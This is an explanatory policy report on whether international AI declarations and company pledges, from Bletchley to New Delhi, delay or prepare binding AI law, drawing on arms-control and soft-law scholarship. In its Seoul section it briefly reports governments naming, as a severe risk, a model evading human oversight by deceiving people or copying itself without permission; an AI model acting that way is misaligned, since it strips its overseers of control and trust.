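# Whether international AI declarations substitute for binding AI rules

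## What declarations and binding rules are, and how one could replace the other

An international AI declaration is a statement of intent that governments agree on and that creates no legal duty. Governments have issued several since 2023, the best known being the Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in Britain in November 2023. A binding rule is a treaty, statute or regulation whose breach has legal consequences, and fewer of these cover AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the European Union's AI Act and a 2024 Council of Europe convention alongside summits, principles and codes of conduct, and reports that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

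People disagree about whether non-binding declarations make binding rules more or less likely. Critics say that declarations let governments look busy while avoiding obligations. Defenders say that they give states common terms for AI dangers, which binding rules can build on. Others say that no binding agreement was on offer, so there was nothing to displace. The critics' charge comes from nuclear arms control, and some of what happened there is relevant to whether the charge is right about AI.

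### Whom each instrument binds

People debating AI governance tend to conflate several kinds of text that differ in who takes on a duty and what happens to someone who breaks it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nobody in law; governments give their word | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | Nobody in law; it recommends action to member states | Criticism, sharper if the state voted in favour |
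| Company pledge | Nobody in law, as a rule; the company gives its word | Bad press; in some countries, action by a regulator if the promise misled customers |
| Statute or regulation | People and companies within its reach | Fines, orders, lawsuits, sometimes prosecution |
| Treaty | The states that have ratified it | Legal claims by other parties, countermeasures, a tribunal ruling if the treaty provides for one |

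The UN General Assembly can set the UN's own budget, but it can only make recommendations on a subject like AI, even when every member votes yes. Its AI resolutions therefore count as declarations in this report. A government usually accepts a treaty's main duties when it ratifies the treaty, not when it signs. Those duties fall on states, so a treaty generally applies to companies only once a country has written its terms into its own law.

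Lawyers use the term "soft law" for norms that states or firms publicly accept without taking on a legal duty. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, instead treat hardness as a matter of degree. They call a rule fully hard if it is legally binding and precise, and a third party such as a court is responsible for interpreting it. A rule is softer if any of these features is weaker, so a ratified treaty can still be soft if its wording lets each party do much as it likes. The AI Act, by contrast, sets a numerical threshold for identifying general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Scholefield and colleagues cite as 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. A developer can work out whether its model exceeds that threshold.

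*Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), by the law professor Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack, collects the usual reasons for choosing binding ("hard") or non-binding ("soft") law. Breaking a binding commitment has worse consequences for a state, and if a treaty leads to domestic legislation, people can invoke that law against their own government. States therefore bargain long and hard before accepting a binding commitment. Soft texts are easier to negotiate and revise, intrude less on sovereignty, and allow companies to take part directly. Some scholars add that states will promise more when they need not worry about enforcement, which can count for or against soft law depending on whether they keep the promises.

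Arms control provides a rough test of how much it matters that a commitment is binding. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, found that of the reciprocal restraints the United States and the Soviet Union undertook in 1963–64, only the one in a ratified treaty was still in effect. In the 1980s President Reagan dropped the SALT II accord on strategic weapons, which the United States had signed but never ratified, and suffered moderate political damage. His attempts to undo the ratified treaty limiting missile defences failed, and it lasted until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. These are a handful of cases from an editor of an arms control magazine, and governments may simply ratify what they already mean to keep. Still, if Bunn is right, declarations are easier to abandon than binding rules, so it matters a good deal whether a declaration delays a binding rule.

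### The lulling critique

In arms control, the lulling critique holds that a weak agreement does harm by reducing people's sense of danger, and so their effort to obtain real protection. Its best-known statement comes from Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan and a fierce critic of arms control. In a February 1983 Newsday story by Roy Gutman, Perle said that democracies would not sacrifice for their security "in the absence of a sense of danger", and that every impression of cooperation with the Soviets lessened that apprehension. Lewis (2009), in *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control*, reprinted the remark and noted that Bob Joseph, a later American official, had used the same argument against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons.

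Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, collected earlier versions of Perle's idea in *Lulling and Stifling* (2014), a post for the blog Arms Control Wonk. Several come from the debate over the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space but allowed underground tests. Robert Strausz-Hupé, a strategist who wanted a harder line in Eastern Europe, testified that one of the treaty's greatest dangers was the psychological atmosphere around it. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the chiefs feared "a euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance and the willingness to pay for defence.

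Krepon also includes the physicist Edward Teller in this group, but the testimony he quotes makes a different point. Teller imagined allies who would find it best to sign while realising, then or later, that the treaty made it harder for the United States to come to their aid. His fear was about alliances and doesn't require anyone to lose their sense of danger, so it is a poor precedent for the claim that declarations make the public complacent.

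Events after 1963 do not fit the prediction very well either. The chiefs recommended safeguards against euphoria and the Senate demanded them, which by Krepon's account led to more than 700 underground tests. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a volume of case studies commissioned by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also examined whether agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. A reviewer for Foreign Affairs wrote that its evidence showed "quite the contrary". *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021) defends a version of the critique, arguing that the United States cut its arsenal under treaties and then often failed to modernise what remained. Both could be true, since a country can spend more on defence overall and still neglect its older missiles.

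But the test ban can also be read in a way that is closer to the AI case. Many people had hoped that the partial ban would lead to a full one. The Los Angeles Times review *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987), which covered the same volume, observed that the treaty had instead worked as a kind of pollution-control law, and that it may even have made the tests more acceptable to the public by pushing them out of sight. If so, the opponents of testing relaxed while the generals stayed alert. The reviewer offered this as a possibility, without polling to support it, but critics of AI declarations have the same pattern in mind.

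Perle and his allies feared that binding treaties would reduce the weapons they relied on for protection, while critics of AI declarations fear that non-binding texts will delay the laws they want for protection. Evidence that arms treaties did not shrink the Pentagon's budget is therefore weak evidence about whether a summit declaration makes legislators feel less urgency to pass laws.

Henry Kissinger's reply to critics who feared that arms control would lull the public also applies to AI declarations. Defending the SALT I accords at a White House briefing, he said that the country could not be asked to keep up unavoidable tension merely to carry out programmes that its survival required anyway. Anyone who opposes a modest AI declaration because it might calm people down needs to answer this argument. It bears on whether to sign a declaration, but leaves open whether signing would calm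 people down.

### Three routes from a declaration to fewer rules

"Declarations replace rules" can describe several different processes, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Perle described the relaxation route, in which the public and legislators hear that governments have dealt with AI risk, worry less, and ask for less. People have to notice the declaration and believe it protects them, and their reduced worry then has to influence someone who can vote on a bill. The first step is probably the weakest, because many voters are unlikely to be able to name a summit communiqué, though legislators and their staff might. Experiments on company pledges and public demand for regulation test part of this chain.

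A declaration can replace binding rules by giving a government credit for acting on AI, even if the public stays as worried as before. A minister facing questions about AI points to the summit, and the pressure on the government falls. This route suits a government that would rather not legislate, and it can work on an audience of a few journalists and backbenchers. Officials then cite the declaration as a reason why a law can wait, which would not show up in opinion polls.

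Declarations could also divert officials' time and staff from work on a treaty. The 1990s offer a loose precedent. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a study of arms control, some who wanted to reduce shared nuclear dangers turned in that decade to voluntary transparency measures and joint threat-reduction projects, because they expected quicker results than from treaties, with their lengthy negotiations and contentious ratification fights. They may have been right, which makes the episode hard to use as a warning. Diversion is also more plausible for treaties than for statutes, because the diplomats who negotiate summit texts are roughly the people who would negotiate a treaty, while other ministries and parliaments handle most domestic AI bills.

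### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

The lulling critique was a political argument made in hearings and interviews. Legal scholars have discussed the same issue in more careful terms. Shaffer and Pollack describe three possible relations between soft and hard law. The two can be alternatives, with states choosing whichever suits the problem. They can be complements, where a non-binding text prepares the way for a binding one or later fills in its details. Or they can be antagonists, where states promote one to undermine the other. In Shaffer and Pollack's view, most earlier writing had dealt only with alternatives and complements, and so gave too optimistic a picture of how international law develops.

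Shaffer and Pollack argue that the relation between soft and hard law depends mainly on how far powerful states disagree about who gains. Much of the theory of international law borrows the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all players would be better off cooperating but are tempted to cheat. Monitoring and enforcement help reduce cheating. Shaffer and Pollack think that many real negotiations face a different obstacle. Every state would gain from a common standard, but each wants the standard to be its own so that others have to adjust. When this conflict is mild, they expect soft law to build towards hard law. When it is severe and several international bodies have a claim on the subject, they expect states to take their case to whichever body favours them and use its texts against the others. Their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically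 modified food.

*The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2010), a blog post that gives the short version of the argument, distinguishes two kinds of antagonism between hard (binding) and soft (nonbinding) law. Two texts may contradict each other, or states may deliberately use new, typically soft provisions to weaken existing, mostly hard ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) applied this to security, including the doctrine of a "responsibility to protect" populations by force, and concluded that soft-law pronouncements had undermined long-standing binding norms and made the basic rules less clear.

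The scheme fits AI imperfectly. The antagonists in their scheme are mostly new soft texts aimed at existing law, while the complaint about AI declarations is largely that they head off law nobody has written yet. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, seven months after Bletchley. The scheme can naturally be extended to cover the pre-empting of future rules, but this is harder to document because there is no earlier rule whose weakening anyone could observe.

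Shaffer and Pollack also argue for focusing on what states and other actors do with legal instruments, since the instruments themselves are not agents. Applied to AI, this separates two claims. The first is that a government might promote a declaration in order to prevent binding rules. The second is that declarations could lead to fewer binding rules through relaxation or diversion, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted binding rules. Proof of good intentions would rebut only the first claim.

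### What a claim of substitution asserts

A declaration substitutes for binding rules when it makes them later, weaker or less likely than they would have been without it. It is a stepping stone when it makes them earlier, stronger or more likely. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, distinguishes compliance, where behaviour merely matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule caused the behaviour. Substitution, like effectiveness, is a causal claim, but it concerns a declaration's effect on laws rather than a rule's effect on conduct.

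This is why a signed declaration followed by no law does not establish substitution. Suppose that, with no summit, a parliament has a 20 per cent chance of passing an AI law within three years. If its government attends a summit and signs a declaration, that chance might fall to 10 per cent if the declaration substitutes for law, stay at 20 if it has no effect, or rise to 40 if it is a stepping stone to law. The most likely outcome in all three cases is that no law passes, with probabilities of 90, 80 and 60 per cent. The absence of a law in one country is therefore only weak evidence for substitution. On these invented numbers, it is one and a half times as probable if the declaration substitutes for law as if it is a stepping stone.

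A declaration may partly substitute for binding rules even if a law passes after the signing. Such a law would be four times as probable under the stepping-stone hypothesis as under the substitution hypothesis, but it might still be weaker or later than the one parliament would have passed without a summit to point to.

Real cases are harder to judge than the arithmetic, because governments choose whether to sign. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, in a passage that Shaffer and Pollack cite, describe soft law as a second-best option that states create because negotiations over hard law have failed. In such cases, the declaration and the missing law have a common cause and neither explains the other, though the declaration can look like a substitute. The opposite bias can arise if governments already preparing a bill are the keenest to host summits and sign declarations. A declaration might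 also speed up a national statute while delaying a treaty, so anyone who claims substitution has to specify which rule was lost.

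## What the Bletchley, Seoul and General Assembly texts commit anyone to

How much a declaration could replace binding rules depends partly on what its parties commit to. Most clauses in diplomatic texts open with a verb that shows the level of commitment. Governments use "recognise" or "affirm" to record an opinion, and "encourage" or "call upon" to make a request, usually of somebody else. They use "resolve" or "decide" to announce what they will do themselves, which may be something as easy as meeting again.

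### The Bletchley Declaration

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park took place on 1–2 November 2023. The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, making the current total 29 countries and the EU.

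Much of the Bletchley Declaration describes the risks of AI. It focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments attribute the danger to deliberate misuse and problems of control, and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accept that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is a strong statement for a text that both the United States and China endorsed.

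The Bletchley Declaration commits governments mainly to discussion and research. They resolve to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and sustain a global dialogue while continuing research. They also undertake to identify and understand the risks, and to act on them "as appropriate".

The Bletchley Declaration covers regulation mainly in the agenda near its end, where the governments say they will focus on building "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country makes its own. They add that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. The policies are to include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. An earlier clause has countries consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate"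 regulatory approach, which a minister could quote either for or against an AI bill.

The Bletchley Declaration uses even softer language for companies. The governments affirm that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They also encourage "all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but they assign no one to decide what is appropriate in each context.

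The only date in the Bletchley Declaration is in its last line, where the governments say they look forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration doesn't require any government to report on anything, and no body checks whether governments follow it.

A smaller group went a little further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate statement about working together on testing, made by leaders of ten countries and the EU and by AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU were the parties to the Seoul Declaration six months later.

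### What governments agreed at Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21–22 May 2024. Governments agreed on three documents and companies accepted a fourth, though press coverage often refers to "the Seoul declaration" as if there were only one. The three government documents appear together in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

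Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its main verbs are affirm, recognise, call for, advocate and aim. In its most concrete clause, the leaders support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they express a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Steps towards it "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations jointly. The leaders also "note" the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that the commitments exist without endorsing their contents.

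The Seoul Ministerial Statement, dated 22 May, had a wider membership of 27 countries and the EU. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley declaration but not this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, described the signatories to most of the Seoul texts as generally a group of Western-allied democracies. That description fits the leaders' declaration well but the ministers' statement poorly, since Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were parties to the latter.

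The ministers described risk more precisely than the Bletchley governments had. They identified two kinds of capability that could make a model severely dangerous. It might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This is probably the most useful summit clause for someone pressing a government to legislate. But a "framework" need not be a law, and the clause covers only models that are commercially or publicly available, not those a developer keeps for its own use.

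The ministers also set themselves something close to a deadline. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could meet that ambition without any threshold taking effect, because the proposals only had to be developed, not adopted. The UK government's press release about the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". On thresholds, the ministers themselves used "plan", "aim" or equivalent verbs, but not "commit".

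In the Ministerial Statement, the ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and with a Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state actors. These obligations were already binding, and the statement does not change them.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, are a pledge by companies. Nine of the original 16 firms were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations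 joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

All the firms committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The four late joiners made this commitment three days before the deadline. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which it will not accept, and what it does when a model reaches a limit.

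The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, sets out eight promises. The companies will:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one;
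3. explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models they have not released;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the limit;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. stick to the first five promises, by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources;
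7. tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society;
8. explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others outside the company help to assess its risks and its adherence to its own framework.

The last sentence of the fourth promise is the strongest in any of the summit texts. It commits the companies, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. No government made a comparable promise, for instance to stop a company from deploying such a model.

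But each company sets its own thresholds. Under the pledge, these should draw on input from trusted actors, including the company's home government as appropriate, and should be consistent with international agreements that government has joined. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could satisfy most of this by setting thresholds so high that its models never come near them. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give their reasons.

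They also affirmed that they would follow current good practice. This includes red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users tell when audio or images come from AI. These practices are separate from the eight numbered promises and have no date attached.

No outside body has a mandate to check compliance. If details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Researchers who later checked compliance have therefore relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish.

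### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN resolutions have no signatories. The 193-member General Assembly adopted all three AI resolutions without a vote, meaning that no member asked for one. Staying silent shows less support than voting in favor, though journalists sometimes call this a unanimous vote, as DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) did. Co-sponsoring a draft is a better sign of enthusiasm, but the number of co-sponsors depends on the date of the count.

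The United States led the first resolution, number 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), listed 55 sponsors on 11 March, without China. Mishra reported in the UN News article *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that there were more than 120 by the day of adoption, and DW counted China among them.

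The resolution has 13 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that follow the preamble. In two of them the Assembly "resolves" to bridge digital divides between and within countries and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI in support of the UN's development goals. In most of the rest it encourages, calls upon or acknowledges. The firmest request, in paragraph 5, is for states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution does not assign anyone to identify such systems.

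Paragraph 6 matters most for binding rules. In it, the Assembly encourages states to develop domestic regulation and to support both testing of AI systems before deployment and ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents. But this applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, so a state that does nothing can cite other priorities. The Assembly also encourages companies to obey the laws that apply to them, which they were already required to do. The resolution contains no deadline and no request for a report on how states respond.

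*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, concluded that the resolution contains goals and principles but creates no rules. The resolution also does not start a process for drafting a binding instrument. Its account of risk is quite different from Bletchley's. The Assembly worried that badly designed or misused AI could hold back development, entrench discrimination, undermine privacy and raise the risk of accidents. The resolution does not address catastrophic harm or models escaping human control.

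China introduced the second resolution, 78/311, on 1 July 2024. China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, reports over 140 co-sponsors, and the United States supported the resolution, according to the American Society of International Law note. The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is mostly about helping developing countries acquire AI skills, infrastructure and finance. It encourages states to cooperate, with technology transfer to happen "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of the technology free to refuse.

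This resolution does include a reporting duty, but it falls on the UN Secretary-General rather than on states. The Assembly asked for a report at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity. The request does not cover whether anyone has done what the resolution encourages.

The United States and China each backed the other's text, which probably reflects both real common ground and the fact that neither text required them to give anything up. The two governments could agree that AI should be safe and widely shared while disagreeing about nearly everything a binding rule would have to settle.

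The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (79/325, 26 August 2025), differs in its main verbs, which are "establishes", "decides", "requests" and "requires". The Assembly can use them because the resolution concerns the UN's own bodies and processes.

A General Assembly resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This means it can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. Its co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

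The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and others. The first is scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each alongside an existing UN event. The panel presents its report at the dialogue, and the co-chairs write a summary. After the second meeting's consultations, governments are meant to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a broader 2024 UN agreement on digital policy. At that review, during the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

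The General Assembly resolution does not oblige any state or company to give the panel information or respond to its findings. It "requires" something only of candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. Funding is not guaranteed either, since support for the panel and the dialogue has to come from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

### Military AI

All three resolutions leave out military AI. The Assembly defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, for the purposes of 78/265, as systems in the non-military domain. In 78/311, it said that the resolution does not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes.

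The exclusion in 79/325 grew during the negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft, it covered only the resolution itself. The July draft extended it to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the final text kept that wording. Under the June wording, the panel's scientists might have argued that they could study military systems even though the resolution was about civilian ones.

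The United States was addressing military AI separately, through a political declaration on responsible military use that it had drafted. That declaration was also non-binding, and 54 countries had backed it by the American Society of International Law note's count. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly she hoped the talks on 78/265 would be a model for later ones on peace and security. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't exclude military uses, but it doesn't mention weapons or armed forces either. So the AI texts do little about the kind of danger that the lulling critique was originally about.

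### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit on 10–11 February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The United States and Britain declined to endorse it, although Britain had founded the summit series and both had been party to every government text at Bletchley and Seoul.

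The Paris statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs, market concentration, energy use and the public interest. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Seoul ministers had intended work on thresholds for severe risk to be ready for the Paris summit, and it was the only work for which they had set a date. The Paris signatories adopted no such thresholds, and their statement included nothing from that work.

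The American and British governments had different objections. The British government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it finds a text too weak or because it dislikes the text's direction.

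A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, from a summit on 19 February 2026. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) printed the full text and reported 88 endorsements as of 21 February, including China's and the EU's. Its headline counts all 88 as countries, but the body makes clear that some are international organisations.

The New Delhi text has seven themes, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI. Its parties "take note" of seven charters, platforms and guides, most of them labelled voluntary. The fairly short document uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, but never "risk" or "safety". A section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

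At Bletchley, for example, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of frontier risks was "especially urgent", whereas at New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects remains important".

The weaker safety content of the New Delhi text may reflect who set the agenda more than any decision to back away from obligations. Britain had called a summit about safety, while India called one about development and invited a much larger group of countries, many of which worry more about going without AI than about frontier models. Still, the American and British signatures at New Delhi also fit the idea that governments signed more readily as the texts asked less of them. Britain's stated objections to the Paris text seem to apply to the New Delhi text too, since the latter has no governance machinery and nothing specific about national security.

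### How the texts compare

| Text | Whom it addresses | Deadline | Monitoring | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments; encourages developers | None; hopes to meet again in 2024 | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Governments | None | None; intention to report progress on safety science | None |
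| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Governments; encourages developers | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, as an ambition | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The 16, later 20, companies | Safety framework by the Paris summit | Companies' own public disclosure | None; companies explain changes of approach |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | UN members, companies, UN agencies | None | None | None |
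| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | UN members, UN agencies | Report due at the Assembly's eightieth session | Secretary-General reports on developing countries' needs | None |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | UN bodies and officials, panel candidates | Annual report and annual meeting | Panel assesses AI, not states' conduct | None for states; Assembly may end both bodies |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments | None for safety rules | None | None |
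| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Governments | None | None | None |

The company pledge is more specific than any of the state texts. It sets out what document companies will publish, by when, what it must contain, and a condition under which a company will stop. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the pledge is fairly precise but imposes no legal obligation and has no outside body to interpret it. Resolution 79/325 is just as precise about the size of a panel and the length of a meeting, but not about what AI developers or regulators should do.

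At Seoul, Samsung committed to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris, and anyone can look up whether it did. In the Bletchley Declaration, countries including Kenya and the United States resolved to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that one of them had failed to do so.

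## The critics' case: declarations let governments appear to act

Critics of AI declarations all say that declarations let leaders appear to act, but differ on what rules they want. They fall roughly into three groups. Human rights organisations want laws that people harmed by AI can enforce. Campaigners and journalists who fear a catastrophe want a binding international agreement soon. Some scholars think governments produce so many texts that it is hard to notice how little they have decided.

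### Rights organisations want enforceable law

Amnesty International criticized the Bletchley Declaration within days. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab said that the declaration paid "lip service" to human rights, because governments had left out their existing duties under human rights law. They also argued that talk of a "Terminator-style rise of machines" had drawn attention away from people whom AI was already harming, such as those who depend on automated welfare systems and those exposed to facial recognition at protests. They added that no human rights group had been present.

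Nolan and Maryam argued that if a government institute tests a system and reports that it discriminates, only enforceable law obliges the developer to act on the report and gives the people affected a way to seek justice. They welcomed much of the executive order on AI that President Biden issued just before the summit, but still asked for binding regulation in both countries.

Amnesty made a similar argument after the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty criticized the summit for securing no concrete commitments to halt "destructive practices", citing predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and said that voluntary pledges do not substitute for enforceable regulation. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the event promised "little more than spectacle".

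Amnesty's point about substitution is that a pledge cannot do what a law does. This is true, since a person who wrongly loses a benefit cannot sue under the New Delhi Declaration. But the claim that declarations delay binding rules is a separate one.

Nolan and Maryam came closer to that claim at the end of their article. They said that some states, including Britain and the United States, were pushing to weaken the Council of Europe's planned AI convention by excluding the private sector and adding loopholes for national security. They then asked whether the Bletchley Park summit was a distraction meant to produce "performative and non-binding policy". If they were right about the negotiations, two governments were promoting a non-binding text while weakening a binding one, which is close to what Shaffer and Pollack call antagonism. The link between the summit and the push to weaken the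 convention is doubtful, and Nolan and Maryam raised it only as a question. Both governments might have wanted a weak convention even without the summit.

### Safety advocates worry about lost time

People who fear losing control of advanced AI had a better opinion of Bletchley. Many of them were disappointed instead by the Paris summit in February 2025. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called the proceedings a "pantomime of progress". According to the article, President Macron had turned a safety summit into a showcase for French start-ups, and the organisers had relegated an international scientific report on AI safety to a side event.

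Transformer's main concern was time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just predicted human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If the developers were right, Transformer concluded, governments had perhaps two years to reach an agreement. On that timeline, a summit that produces nothing does harm even if it reassures nobody, because the next one may be a year away.

The strength of the argument depends on how accurate the forecast is, and company heads have reasons to say that their products will soon be very powerful. If very powerful AI were actually ten years away, the argument would still have some force, but a wasted summit would matter much less. The argument also assumes that governments would have used the time better without a summit, but leaders who had not gone to Paris might have spent the week on something unrelated to AI.

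Transformer saw value in some declarations. It credited Bletchley with a serious focus on catastrophic risk and Seoul with commitments on risk thresholds, and it condemned the governments at Paris for ignoring both. That criticism makes sense only if the earlier non-binding texts could have led to further action.

Just after the Bletchley summit, Emma DeSouza (2023) warned in *Despite the Headlines and Handshakes, We Are No More Prepared* about how long global rules take, using climate policy as her example. More than two decades passed between the 1992 Earth Summit and the Paris Agreement, and she noted that every G20 country was still falling short on implementation. The comparison isn't quite right, because governments signed a binding framework treaty on climate in 1992 and spent the following decades trying to strengthen it. The climate case suggests that global rules take a long time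 however they begin, which is a problem for anyone who needs them within two years, but it doesn't show that a non-binding start delays them further.

Johanna Weaver, who directs a technology policy centre at the Australian National University, made a milder version of the complaint. In comments to Scimex (2023), an Australian science news service, she called Bletchley an important milestone but "lacking in urgency", because governments had not named specific safeguards or a timeline.

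### Scholars see a spectacle

In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, described the accumulation of summits, codes and principles as "governance spectacle". She argued that symbolic gestures at summits risk obscuring the need for enforceable global rules. She gave 20 examples of AI governance initiatives and classed three as laws or binding regulations: the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and China's measures on labelling AI-generated content. She chose the examples as illustrations, so the proportion says little about how many initiatives are binding overall. A minister could still cite such a list as evidence that governments are regulating AI.

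Csernatoni argues that having so many texts does harm in two ways. Companies can pick which guidelines to follow, and governments compete to have their own standards adopted, some of them to avoid regulation. Both problems could arise even if every text were sincere and sensible and none of them reassured the public.

She called Bletchley an "important first step" and wanted later summits to lead to binding agreements. She was also unsure whether a unified global framework was achievable, given how far governments' values and interests diverge. She found the binding Council of Europe convention weak in places, with vague duties and no robust mechanism for reporting or enforcement, so a treaty can also let governments appear to act.

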